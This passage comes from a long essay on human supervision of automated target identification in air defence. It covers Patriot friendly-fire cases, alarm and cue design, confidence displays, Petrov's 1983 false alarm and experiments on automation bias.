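where D is the detection distance, d the closest acceptable interception, v the missile's speed, u the interceptor's speed and t the time the software needs.

If two missiles arrive together and the operator handles them in turn, the operator has 2.5 seconds for each. If a useful check takes longer than that, an operator who must give approval either checks too late to stop the missile or approves without checking, which adds a small delay and no safety. Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts this argument in the case of a mass ballistic missile attack. He warns that operators who trust the automation too little can also cause a failure by controlling it too tightly.

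The war provides some support. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and the Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. None of the nine caused damage or loss of life. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force insisted on approving every Patriot launch itself. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile would often have arrived before the approval did. His view was not tested, because no more missiles came.

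When there is no time to check, whether to fire automatically or not at all depends on the earlier threshold rule, which weighs the probability that the object is hostile against the harm from each of the two errors. A lock is therefore easiest to defend when few types of object can appear and they look very different to the sensors, when there are few bystanders, and when delay would be very harmful. Having few, easily distinguished types of object and few bystanders keeps the probability high that an object declared hostile is hostile. Having few bystanders also limits the harm when a declaration is wrong.

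Safeguard, an American system built in the 1970s to intercept the opening salvo of nuclear missiles at the edge of space, met these conditions about as well as any weapon could. Patriot's automatic mode used engagement logic adapted from Safeguard's, but it operated much lower down, among returning aircraft. Hawley regards this transfer as the original mistake. If the odds in Iraq before any reading were roughly 4,000 to 1 in favour of a friendly aircraft, a declaration of "missile" was 90 per cent certain only when the readings were 36,000 times as likely from a missile as from such an aircraft. Criteria that a descending Tornado could satisfy almost certainly did not provide evidence that strong, though a clean ballistic trajectory might.

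The example contact fails the test on time as well. Its possible classifications are all aircraft, and an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second takes 160 seconds to cover 40 kilometres. A fighter could release a weapon well before then, but there is probably still time for another transponder challenge, which is worth making because there is a 45 per cent chance that the contact is not hostile.

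A designer can set different firing rules for different objects. The software could fire by itself only on objects moving faster than any aircraft, and never inside a corridor reserved for returning flights. It could also wait until the last moment at which an interceptor would still arrive in time. That might have saved the Tornado, although waiting can leave no time for a second shot. Patriot's all-or-none mode allowed few such distinctions. After the war, the Army recommended operating the system manually and marking out safe areas for friendly aircraft, in an official briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, and pointed out that this would need new software, displays and training.

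### What becomes of the operator

A person who can only approve or veto spends most of a shift watching a system that needs no intervention. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), people moved from control to supervision lose track of the situation, and their skills decay. When the symbol appears, the operator must work out what has been happening and then judge whether the label makes sense, all within the few seconds that the time budget leaves.

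Patriot's record is weaker evidence for skill decay than for passive monitoring. The Army reduced its crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, so many of the operators in 2003 may never have had the skills that automation is supposed to erode. But the practical result is similar. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its formal mode. In a later operational test of an upgrade meant to fix Patriot's faults, he still saw frequent simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them.

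A veto can also come too late, or fail to reach anyone. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook a Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea for a threat and shot it down (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment*, 2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that people aboard either ignored calls to cease fire or did not hear them, and that the Navy partly blamed a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Neither account describes a label that the crew could not change, so the case is evidence about vetoes, not locked declarations.

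People also shoot down friendly aircraft without any such lock. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces brought down three American F-15Es. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* points to a piloted fighter rather than a Patriot battery.

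## Warnings and cues

A warning, such as a tone, alerts the operator, who then has to find out what caused it. A cue, such as a box around part of a radar image, shows the operator where to look. Unlike a locked declaration, neither tells the operator what the contact is. For the example contact, scored 0.55 for hostile fighter, either would draw the operator's eye to the track and leave "airliner" and "friendly aircraft" open. If the operator does nothing, the system neither fires nor names the contact.

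An alarm leaves the operator free to choose which identities to consider and what to conclude. It has more influence over which contact the operator investigates first, because a contact with an alarm draws attention away from contacts without one. Operators can misjudge either kind of contact.

### Compliance and reliance

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer drew the distinction between compliance and reliance. An operator complies by turning to a track as soon as the tone sounds, and relies by carrying on with the radio log because no tone has sounded. The omission errors in Skitka's experiments came from too much reliance.

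False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because operators who have checked many false alarms respond to the next alarm slowly or not at all (the "cry-wolf" effect). Misses should mainly reduce reliance, because operators who know that the system misses events keep watching the raw display. Lowering the alarm threshold causes fewer misses but more false alarms, so it should make operators respond less readily to alarms but leave them more attention for their other work.

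In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested imperfect alerts on student pilots, twelve in each of two experiments. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half were conflicts. The basic alert was right about 75 per cent of the time in both experiments. Per 80 aircraft, it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in the first experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second.

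When a lower alert threshold produced more false alarms and fewer misses, the pilots' tracking error was 11 per cent lower, as expected if they did not check the traffic display while the alert was silent. They also responded about a second more slowly in some conditions, though not overall. Both results fit Meyer's account. But Wickens and Colcombe also compared how fast pilots responded to correct alarms and to conflicts the alert had missed, and by this measure the lower threshold raised both compliance and reliance with a simple on-off alert. The pilots were also much better at telling conflicts from other traffic, with a sensitivity score of 3.38 compared with 1.89, where 0 is guessing. Slower responses may have helped by giving each conflict time to develop, but the researchers could not fully explain so large a gain, and they were comparing two small, separate groups of pilots.

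Other experiments disagree about how separate the two effects are. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) contrasts two of them. In a 2006 study by Dixon and Wickens, false alarms affected compliance and misses affected reliance, more or less independently. In a 2007 study by the same two researchers and McCarley, misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both, perhaps because they made people trust the whole system less.

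Chen and Terrence suspected that differences between people might explain the conflict. They had 24 students each act as the gunner in a simulated armoured vehicle while also looking after a ground robot and answering questions over the radio. An aid signalled the direction of hostile targets with an icon on the screen and a vibrating belt. For half the students, the aid signalled all ten targets but also gave eight false alarms. For the rest, it gave no false alarms but signalled only two of the ten. Both versions were right in 12 cases out of 20.

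Students who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention did better with the aid that missed targets. They searched for themselves and found more targets than it signalled, but when the aid gave false alarms, they ignored many of its signals, including correct ones. Students who rated themselves as poor at this did better with the aid that gave false alarms. They followed the alarms, which worked well when the aid never missed a target, but they also assumed that no alarm meant no target when the aid missed eight in ten. This could reconcile the earlier findings, but only twelve students used each version, so the groups were very small once they were divided by attention.

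False alarms do not always reduce compliance either. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, had 60 students steer a simulated mining drill and switch to a hidden window to see whether a cart was full. An alarm told them when to look. Four versions of the alarm were equally good at telling full carts from the rest but had different thresholds, with false-alarm rates from 3 to 15 per cent. Students answered about 97 per cent of alarms whichever version they had, and the versions with more misses did not make them look more often unprompted. (The paper uses Meyer's two terms the other way round.)

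The simplest explanation is that checking took the students away from drilling for only a few seconds, while a full cart was worth more than half a minute of drilling. Answering nearly every alarm was therefore sensible by the earlier rule for when to check. Every version of the alarm was also right more often than not, and the students were not told when it had missed a cart.

Air defence differs on both points. A check may use up most of the time available, and in the example of 1,000 contacts, 49 of the 68 flags were false. There was only one miss, and the operator might never learn of it. Compliance is therefore likely to fall well before reliance does. About 70 per cent of the alarms in the second cockpit experiment were correct, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming the same benefits in systems where most alarms are false.

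### Alarms with more than two levels

An alarm with a single level sounds the same tone for a near-certain hostile and a marginal one. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz studied the likelihood alarm, which has several levels according to how probable the danger is. A second, stricter threshold would apply this idea to the 1,000 contacts. Suppose it catches 14 of the 20 hostiles with about 5 false flags. The other flagged contacts go into a band marked "possible".

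| Signal | Hostile | Not hostile | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probable" | 14 | 5 | 74% |
| "Possible" | 5 | 44 | 10% |
| None | 1 | 931 | 0.1% |

The system flags the same 68 contacts as before, but the operator can now tell which to check first. With time to check only 20, an operator choosing at random among 68 identical flags would find between five and six hostiles on average, while one starting with the "probable" band would find 14. With time to check all 68, both would find 19, so the extra level helps only when time is short. However, an operator who learns to ignore "possible" flags will miss a quarter of the hostiles.

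According to Wickens and Colcombe, the likelihood alarm studied by Sorkin and his colleagues improved performance on the task it supported when the accompanying tracking task was hard, but it did not improve the tracking. St. John and Manes (2002) found that graded visual information made people more accurate in a search task performed on its own.

Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit. In half of their sessions, the alert had a middle level for aircraft passing at three or four miles, signalled by an amber border or a voice saying "traffic traffic". Pilots detected conflicts no better with three levels than with two. With three levels, their tracking was about 7 per cent worse in the first experiment. In the second, the visual three-level alert slowed them when tracking was difficult, which is when a graded alarm should be most useful.

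The accuracy of the alerts may explain this. In the first experiment, 78 per cent of the two-level alarms were correct, compared with 81 per cent of the top-level alarms in the three-level version. In the second, the figures were 72 and 71 per cent. The middle level was right about half the time, and about half of all the aircraft were conflicts, so a pilot who saw an amber border knew roughly as much as he would have with no alert system. In the example of 1,000 contacts, by contrast, the stricter threshold raises the share of correct flags from 28 to 74 per cent. An extra level is worth having if it separates cases that the operator would treat differently, and the cockpit experiment hardly tested that.

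### How reliable an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be to help. Chen and Terrence quote the estimate as 0.70, below which an aid was worse than none. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 0.75 and add that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

This is a useful warning against assuming that any help is better than none, but it does not work as a general standard because an overall percentage depends heavily on the base rate. In the 1,000-contact example, the system classifies 95 per cent of contacts correctly even though 72 per cent of its alarms are false, and an alarm that never sounded would be correct for 98 per cent.

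An aid's value at a given accuracy also depends on the number of possible answers. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), reviews experiments in which people identified ships of seven types from infrared images. In one, by Weisgerber and Savage, an aid that was right only half the time improved accuracy. In a follow-up by Kibbe and Weisgerber, aids that were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time produced a significant improvement, but one that was right half the time did not. An aid that is right half the time provides some information about seven types, because guessing is right one time in seven, but it provides none about whether a target is "hostile" or "not hostile" if the two are equally common.

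### What cues do to a search

A cue saves time because the operator no longer has to inspect everything. Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a simple model of this. If there are n objects, each takes T seconds to inspect, and confirming and reporting the target takes a seconds, then an unaided search takes on average

a + nT/2,

because the searcher finds the target about halfway through. With a perfect cue, it takes a + T. Using their estimates from an earlier experiment, 4.6 seconds for a and 0.33 for T, searching 33 objects takes about 10 seconds unaided and 5 with a cue. All of the saving comes from objects that nobody looks at, which is harmless only if the cue is right and there is nothing else to find.

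See and colleagues tested cues on real radar images. Twelve observers had to find a Scud missile launcher, which was present in all 180 images, and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. They saw each image once without cues and once with four boxes that an algorithm had placed on possible targets. They could switch the boxes off or click outside them. They found the launcher 79 per cent of the time both with and without the boxes, and took about the same time, but their average confidence was 4.4 with the boxes and 4.1 without them.

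The overall figure hides large differences between images:

| Position of the four boxes | Launcher found |
|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 79% |
| All on background | 71% |
| On the launcher and one other vehicle | 80% |
| On the launcher and two other vehicles | 88% |

See and colleagues conclude that entirely false cues are worse than none. They may be right, but the first row averages all the images, while each other row covers a different third of them, and the algorithm may have failed on images that people also found hard. On open ground, observers found every launcher when all the boxes were wrong, but among scattered trees they found 51 per cent, compared with 63 per cent unaided. Their confidence was markedly lower when no vehicle had a box, so they did not simply trust the boxes.

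In an earlier radar study in their review, by Jauer and colleagues, three false cues per image were enough to cancel the benefit of a screening program. Operators picked out targets correctly 67 per cent of the time unaided, 90 per cent with the program when it added one false cue per image, and 67 per cent when it added three.

The form of the cue affects how often people check it. Warden and colleagues had 56 students wear a headset and look for one object among 48 in a room, after seeing a picture of it. The cue was an arrow pointing to the object, a small map marking its position, or a picture of it that stayed in view. For half the students, the cue was wrong on 17 per cent of trials. On those trials, a similar object replaced the target, and the correct response was to report the target absent.

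With the arrow, students in that group were right 89 per cent of the time when the cue was correct and 13 per cent when it was wrong. The results with the map were almost the same. The picture was much slower to use, and students were right 80 per cent of the time when it was correct. When it was wrong, the paper gives their accuracy as 43 per cent in one sentence and implies 57 per cent in the next, but both are far higher than 13 per cent. Students could compare the picture of the target with the object in front of them, whereas with the arrow they had to remember what they were looking for.

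The arrow still helped on balance. Weighting the results for correct and wrong arrows by how often each occurred gives an accuracy of about 76 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for students with no cue. Whether the arrow is worth using depends on how serious the errors are, as it did with Skitka's aid. The estimate for wrong arrows is rough, since each student saw only two.

Cues can also make operators miss objects that are not marked. In an earlier experiment by Chen and Terrence, an aid that made no mistakes helped gunners find more hostile targets, but the gunners noticed significantly fewer civilians, whom the aid never marked. In the 2008 experiment, gunners reported about 36 per cent of civilians with the aid that gave false alarms and 49 per cent with the one that rarely gave alerts. Warden and colleagues describe military studies in which cues in a headset made soldiers less likely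 to detect more important threats that had no cue. An operator can check a wrong cue, but when a good cue draws attention away from an unmarked object, nothing on the display prompts the operator to look for it.

### "Friend" or "unknown"

Some combat identification aids for soldiers show only two results. The soldier points the device at a figure or vehicle, and the device sends a coded challenge. If a friendly transponder replies, the device shows "friend". If there is no reply, it shows "unknown". A "friend" result nearly settles identity, while "unknown" is a warning because the figure could be an enemy, a civilian with no transponder, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

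How likely "unknown" is to mean "enemy" depends on who is there. With Ralston's invented ratio of 2.25 for a missing reply, the same "unknown" means very different things:

| Share of aircraft that are hostile | Chance that an "unknown" is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% |
| 1 in 2 | 69% |

A soldier who has spent a week in a place where most unknowns were enemies may reasonably start to read "unknown" as "enemy", and keep doing so after moving somewhere full of civilians. The device doesn't show that an unknown is now less likely to be an enemy. A label such as "unknown-assume enemy", from the Aegis system that Ralston studied, builds that assumption into the display. The Tornado's crew died partly because a Patriot crew took a missing reply as evidence of an attack.

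Telling users how reliable an aid's answers are may help them decide how much to rely on it. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave participants an identification aid in a simulated infantry task. Participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately to the aid's reliability when the researchers had told them how reliable it was.

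*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment in which participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was there. An aid first answered "present" or "absent", and participants knew that it was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on their group. They made errors on 27 per cent of the slides that the aid got wrong and 13 per cent of those it got right. The researchers interpret this gap as over-reliance, but sensible use of a good aid would also produce a gap. The pattern was the same at every level of reliability, which is more worrying because an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time deserves far more weight than one that is right 60 per cent of the time. The researchers gave the reliability figure only near the start, and suggest that continual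 feedback might have worked better.

For "friend or unknown" aids, the useful figure for a soldier is the share of unknowns that have turned out to be enemies in the current area, which a general accuracy rate does not provide. That figure may not be available early in an operation, in which case it is safest to take "unknown" literally.

### Petrov's alarm

Stanislav Petrov's case is harder, because the warning was presented as nearly certain. On the night of 26 September 1983, Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air-defence forces, was on duty at the command centre for the satellites that watched for American missile launches. A siren sounded and the screen showed a launch from the United States, then four more. The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Petrov's job was to report to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.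 He told them it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov explained his reasoning to The Washington Post in 1999 and to the BBC in 2013. He expected a real American attack to begin with a mass launch, not five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Operators examining the satellite images had seen no missile, but the rules required him to go by the computer. Ground radar showed nothing either, but that was weak evidence because missiles would not yet have come over its horizon.

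Invented numbers can illustrate his main argument. Suppose the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 1,000, a figure set high because the month was tense and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. If such an alert was 1,000 times as likely during an attack as on a quiet night, the odds were now about even. Suppose also that a real attack would open with so few missiles only one time in 20, while a false alarm would show so few four times in five. The small number was then 16 times as likely in a false alarm, which lowered the chance of a real attack to about 6 per cent. The four further launch reports added little evidence of an attack, because a single fault could produce all five.

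The computer rated how well the signal matched a launch and took none of this into account. Petrov was asking whether a launch of that kind made sense. He could ask because the warning left him to decide whether to report it, and he had a few minutes and a telephone. A system that sent the alert straight to the leadership would have skipped his check.

Petrov's case does not show that operators should generally distrust alarms. Real attacks are so rare that an officer who dismissed every alert without thinking would almost certainly have been right that night too. The small number of missiles reported did not prove the alarm false, since an attacker who knew the Soviets expected a large strike could open with a few missiles aimed at their leadership. Petrov told the BBC that he had never been sure the alarm was false, and put the odds at 50-50.

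## A suggested label and its stated confidence

Petrov's computer gave him a single answer, a missile launch, and a rating of that answer's reliability. Many classification systems present an object's identity the same way. For the example contact, the screen might show "hostile fighter, 55 per cent" beside the track, with one control to accept the label and another to replace it. If the operator does nothing, the label remains a suggestion and the system does not fire.

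A suggested label leaves the operator more initiative than a locked declaration. An operator who thinks the contact is an airliner can enter "airliner", and everyone who shares the track will see the correction. But the operator still starts from the software's label. The other two identities are not on the screen, so an operator who wants to consider them has to think of them unaided.

### Status displays and command displays

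A status display shows what the object is ("hostile fighter"), and a command display shows what to do about it ("engage"). Of the four stages of automation, a status display automates the analysis, and a command display also automates the decision.

Status and command displays can lead an operator to opposite actions from the same scores. Under the earlier illustrative costs, engaging the example contact has an expected cost of 33, and holding fire has an expected cost of 5.5. A status display would suggest "hostile fighter", while a command display programmed with those costs would advise "hold fire". An operator who treats "hostile" as an instruction to shoot would do better with the command display. This is an argument for command displays, which can account for costs that a busy operator might not weigh.

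Experiments have mostly favoured status displays, because the aids tested sometimes made mistakes. Crocoll and Coury (1990) had 32 people identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. One group worked without an aid, one saw the aid's identification, one saw its recommendation, and one saw both. Correct advice helped in either form. Wrong advice harmed performance least in the group that saw only the identification. Each group had only eight people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

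Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested 27 pilots on simulated landing approaches in icing conditions. Ice on either the wing or the tail can cause a loss of control, but the two require nearly opposite responses. The pilot should lower the nose and add power if the wing stalls, but pull back and raise the flaps if the tail stalls. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, and nine had a command display. Each pilot flew 20 approaches.

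Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice better. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested 18 people in a simulated targeting task that involved matching friendly units to enemy targets. One aid organised the relevant information, and three others recommended pairings, either as a single choice or as a longer or shorter list. Correct advice made decisions faster. When the aids were right 80 per cent of the time, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. Both kinds of mistake reduced accuracy when the aids were right only 60 per cent of the time.

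So the extra harm from a wrong recommendation appeared with the better aid, probably because people had less reason to check it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found a similar pattern across studies. People made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

A wrong command does more damage than a wrong status report, partly because it is harder to check. A pilot told "ice on the tail" still has to choose a response, and while choosing may notice that the controls do not feel as they should with tail ice. A pilot told to pull back and raise the flaps can act at once. To check that command, the pilot must first work out which diagnosis it assumes, and there may be no time for that.

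A command can also be wrong in more ways than a status report. The software may identify an aircraft correctly but recommend the wrong action because it misjudges how harmful each possible mistake would be. For example, software built for open war may recommend engaging a hostile aircraft that is only patrolling its own border. Some wrong status reports do no harm because the operator would have waited anyway, but a wrong "engage" is less likely to be harmless.

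Whether a command display is worth the risk depends on how often it is right. Let r be that share, G the extra benefit of a correct command over a correct status report, and H the extra harm of a wrong command over a wrong status report. The command display is better when

r > H / (G + H).

If a wrong command does 10 units of extra harm and a correct one brings 2 units of extra benefit, the aid must be right more than 83 per cent of the time for a command display to be the better choice. If a correct command brings no extra benefit, the status display is better for any aid that ever makes a mistake, as Sarter and Schroeder advise. G may be large under severe time pressure, since an operator with three seconds left may get no benefit from a diagnosis. G shrinks when there is more time, and it is probably small for the example contact, which could take more than two minutes to arrive.

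### The NATO identities

A status label does not have to be as blunt as "hostile". NATO forces use a standard vocabulary for the tracks on their displays, and several of its terms leave room for doubt:

| Identity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has evaluated the track yet |
| Unknown | Somebody has evaluated it and could not identify it |
| Assumed friend | Its behaviour, characteristics or origin suggest a friend |
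| Friend | It belongs to friendly forces |
| Neutral | It neither supports nor opposes friendly forces |
| Suspect | Its behaviour, characteristics or origin suggest that it may be hostile |
| Hostile | It belongs to an opposing force or threatens friendly forces |

Standard military symbols also show this doubt. A suspect has a dashed version of the hostile frame, and an assumed friend has a dashed version of the friend frame.

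"Suspect" fits the example contact much better than "hostile" does because it shows that the question is still open. An operator who doubts the software's "hostile" label but cannot prove it wrong can change it to "suspect" without claiming that the contact is an airliner. Separate "pending" and "unknown" labels are also useful, because they show an operator whether a track has yet to be evaluated or was evaluated without a clear result. The friend-or-unknown devices that some soldiers carry cannot make that distinction.

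The vocabulary has no "assumed neutral", though. If the example contact's scores for fighter and airliner were swapped, the most likely identity would be an airliner at 55 per cent, and the operator would have to choose between "neutral", which would overstate the certainty, and "unknown", which would discard the information. "Suspect" also covers a wide range. Contacts with a 55 per cent and an 85 per cent chance of being hostile could both be labelled "suspect", although a commander might well treat them differently. Somebody has to set the rules for what evidence changes "unknown" to "suspect" and "suspect" to "hostile", and those rules involve the same value judgements as the thresholds in Ralston's study of the Aegis labels.

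The seven terms only identify a track. Even when a track is labeled hostile, permission to fire is a separate decision under the rules of engagement. A crew under pressure can treat the label as permission, especially if it has trained to shoot at whatever is marked hostile on the screen.

### Numbers, bands, words and highlights

A designer can also show the machine's confidence directly, as a number ("55 per cent"), a band ("below 70"), a word ("probable"), or a marker that brightens as the score rises.

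Bands are quick to read, but they hide differences between scores in the same band. If the lowest band is "below 70", the example contact looks the same as one with a score of 0.20. This does no harm if the operator only has to decide whether to fire and firing requires 90 per cent, but it matters a good deal if the operator is choosing which contact to send an aircraft to inspect. Band edges, like alarm levels, should be set where the operator's decision would change.

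Words have the same problem, and readers also disagree about what they mean. In the two-level alarm described earlier, "possible" meant a 10 per cent chance of a hostile and "probable" meant 74 per cent. An operator who had never seen those figures could reasonably take "possible" to mean a roughly even chance.

Using brightness to show confidence also affects where the operator looks. If a contact with a score of 0.97 is bright and the example contact is faint, the operator's eye goes to the one that least needs checking. A designer could reverse the scale so that doubtful contacts stand out, but then a near-certain attacker would appear faint.

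Numbers avoid these difficulties but introduce false precision. Suppose the developer based the figure of 55 per cent on 20 test contacts with similar scores, of which 11 were hostile. With so few cases, the true share of hostile contacts could plausibly be from about 34 to 74 per cent. The screen would still show "55", and an operator might rank the contact above another at 52 even though the evidence is too weak to show which is more likely to be hostile.

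*Encoding and Displaying ATR Designations in SAR Images*, a study summarised by the University of Haifa, is the most direct test of these choices and found little difference between them. Twelve expert analysts viewed radar images in which an algorithm had marked possible targets. Some images showed the algorithm's confidence as a number (below 0.70, about 0.80 or over 0.90), some showed the same three levels as different shapes around the object, and some had a plain ellipse with no rating. The analysts found about as many targets with each display and distinguished targets from other objects about equally well. They made slightly fewer false alarms with the plain ellipse, but that difference was only borderline significant.

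As the stated confidence fell, the analysts called fewer of the marked objects targets, whether or not the objects were targets. The ratings changed how willing they were to accept a mark but did not measurably improve their overall ability to tell a target from a rock. One possible explanation is that an expert looking at the image already sees most of what the algorithm detects, so the rating adds little. Another is that twelve people were too few to reveal a modest benefit. The researchers argue that ratings would help in real operations, but their experiment gives no direct support for that.

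Operators may want numbers anyway. Crews of JSTARS, an American aircraft that used radar to track ground vehicles, asked for numeric confidence ratings. Their request deserves some weight because they knew the job, but it doesn't show how well they would have performed with them.

Highlighting has been tested less directly. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), US Army and Tufts University researchers had 40 soldiers in virtual-reality headsets guard a checkpoint. The soldiers had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether an approaching figure in uniform was a friend or an enemy, and to report civilians who appeared in nearby windows. A simulated aid marked the approaching figure with either a yellow box or a soft yellow glow, and it wrongly marked about a third of the civilians in the street. Another set of trials had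 no aid.

The researchers hoped that a softer marker would leave participants more attention for the windows. The glow made almost no difference to their attention to the windows or to how well they told friend from enemy, and they found it less pleasant to use. However, the approaching soldier was the only person in camouflage, so he may have been easy enough to find without a marker. Neither marker changed with how clear or ambiguous the uniform was, so the experiment did not test whether a highlight can usefully convey doubt.

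Participants made many more errors when the researchers blended the friendly and enemy patterns more evenly. They misjudged about 7 per cent of pure patterns, 12 per cent of 65:35 blends and 50 per cent of 51:49 blends, the rate expected from guessing. They also tended to answer "enemy", misjudging 31 per cent of friendly soldiers and 15 per cent of enemies. An aid could have accurately labelled the hardest uniforms "51 per cent enemy", but that figure would not have been enough to decide whether to shoot.

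### When a calibrated number misleads

An operator can draw the wrong conclusion even from a well-calibrated 55 per cent.

People are often poor at combining a test result with a base rate. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. Eleven gave the correct answer, about 2 per cent. The most common answer was 95 per cent. An air-defence operator who reads "95 per cent accurate" on a classifier's data sheet can make the same mistake.

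An operator reading a score on a screen can also make the opposite mistake of correcting for the base rate twice. If the developer calibrated the classifier where hostiles were far more common, the operator should mark the 55 per cent down. But if the developer has already allowed for the local base rate, 55 per cent is right as it stands, and an operator who marks it down because hostiles are rare will badly underrate the danger. The operator can't tell which case applies from the score alone. A display could state the assumed base rate beside the score, though this would add some clutter.

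Operators can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the operator notices that the example contact is flying fast and thinks this triples the odds of a hostile fighter. Multiplying the classifier's odds of 1.22 to 1 by three gives 3.67 to 1, or 79 per cent. But if the classifier has already used speed, the probability is still 55 per cent. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have double-counted the missing transponder reply.

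Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found this error among professional radiologists. An AI system's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but more contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they also double-counted information by treating the predictions as independent of what they already knew.

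A high score also means little when the object is unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a classifier has seen only airliners and fighters, and has learned that each extra 50 metres a second above 300 doubles the odds in favour of a fighter. That may be a fair rule for those aircraft. Now a missile passes at 800 metres a second. If the odds were even at 300, the rule doubles them ten times and the screen shows "fighter, 99.9 per cent". The score is high because the missile is so far from the training examples. The classifier may still have passed its calibration test, because the test included no missiles.

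A separate "unfamiliar object" signal, of the kind that some combat identification designs include, would be more useful here than a more exact percentage.

A display that shows only one label and its confidence omits the second most likely label, even when the object is familiar and the score is reliable. "Hostile fighter, 55 per cent" tells the operator how much doubt there is, but not whether the alternative is an airliner or a cheap drone. Showing several candidate labels at once avoids this problem.

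### How often people switch to the machine's answer

An operator may reject a suggested label, and two large experiments give some evidence of how often people do. Participants classified something, saw a second opinion, and could then change their answer.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, seeing a partly hidden aircraft for only 7 or 10 seconds each time. In most of these rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.

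Participants switched answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, which seem to include rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. With two possible answers and random advice, an adviser should disagree about half of the time. Participants therefore gave way in about 46 per cent of disagreements if nobody switched after agreement, and in fewer if some did.

The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained and others as still being tested. This is a kind of stated confidence, but in the adviser generally rather than in its answer about a particular aircraft. The better description raised switching by less than two percentage points. People's own ability had a larger effect on how they treated the AI. With AI advice, those who got every practice aircraft right switched in about 18 per cent of rounds, and those who got none right switched in more than 25 per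 cent.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people knew about AI. They estimate that the rate of switching answers after AI advice rose from 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience to 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. They attribute the peak to automation bias among people who know enough to be confident in AI but too little to see its limits. But the measure counts switches from wrong answers to right ones as well as the reverse, so more switching does not necessarily mean more bias. The average participant also got only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft right, little better than chance, and so had good reason to take advice.

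Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found people more willing to defer to a machine. They ran two experiments, with 135 and 423 people, presented as a drone mission in which mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

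When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent, which is below chance, in the second. The robot's appearance mattered little. In the second experiment, participants reversed 68 per cent of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65 per cent when the machine only displayed its answer as text.

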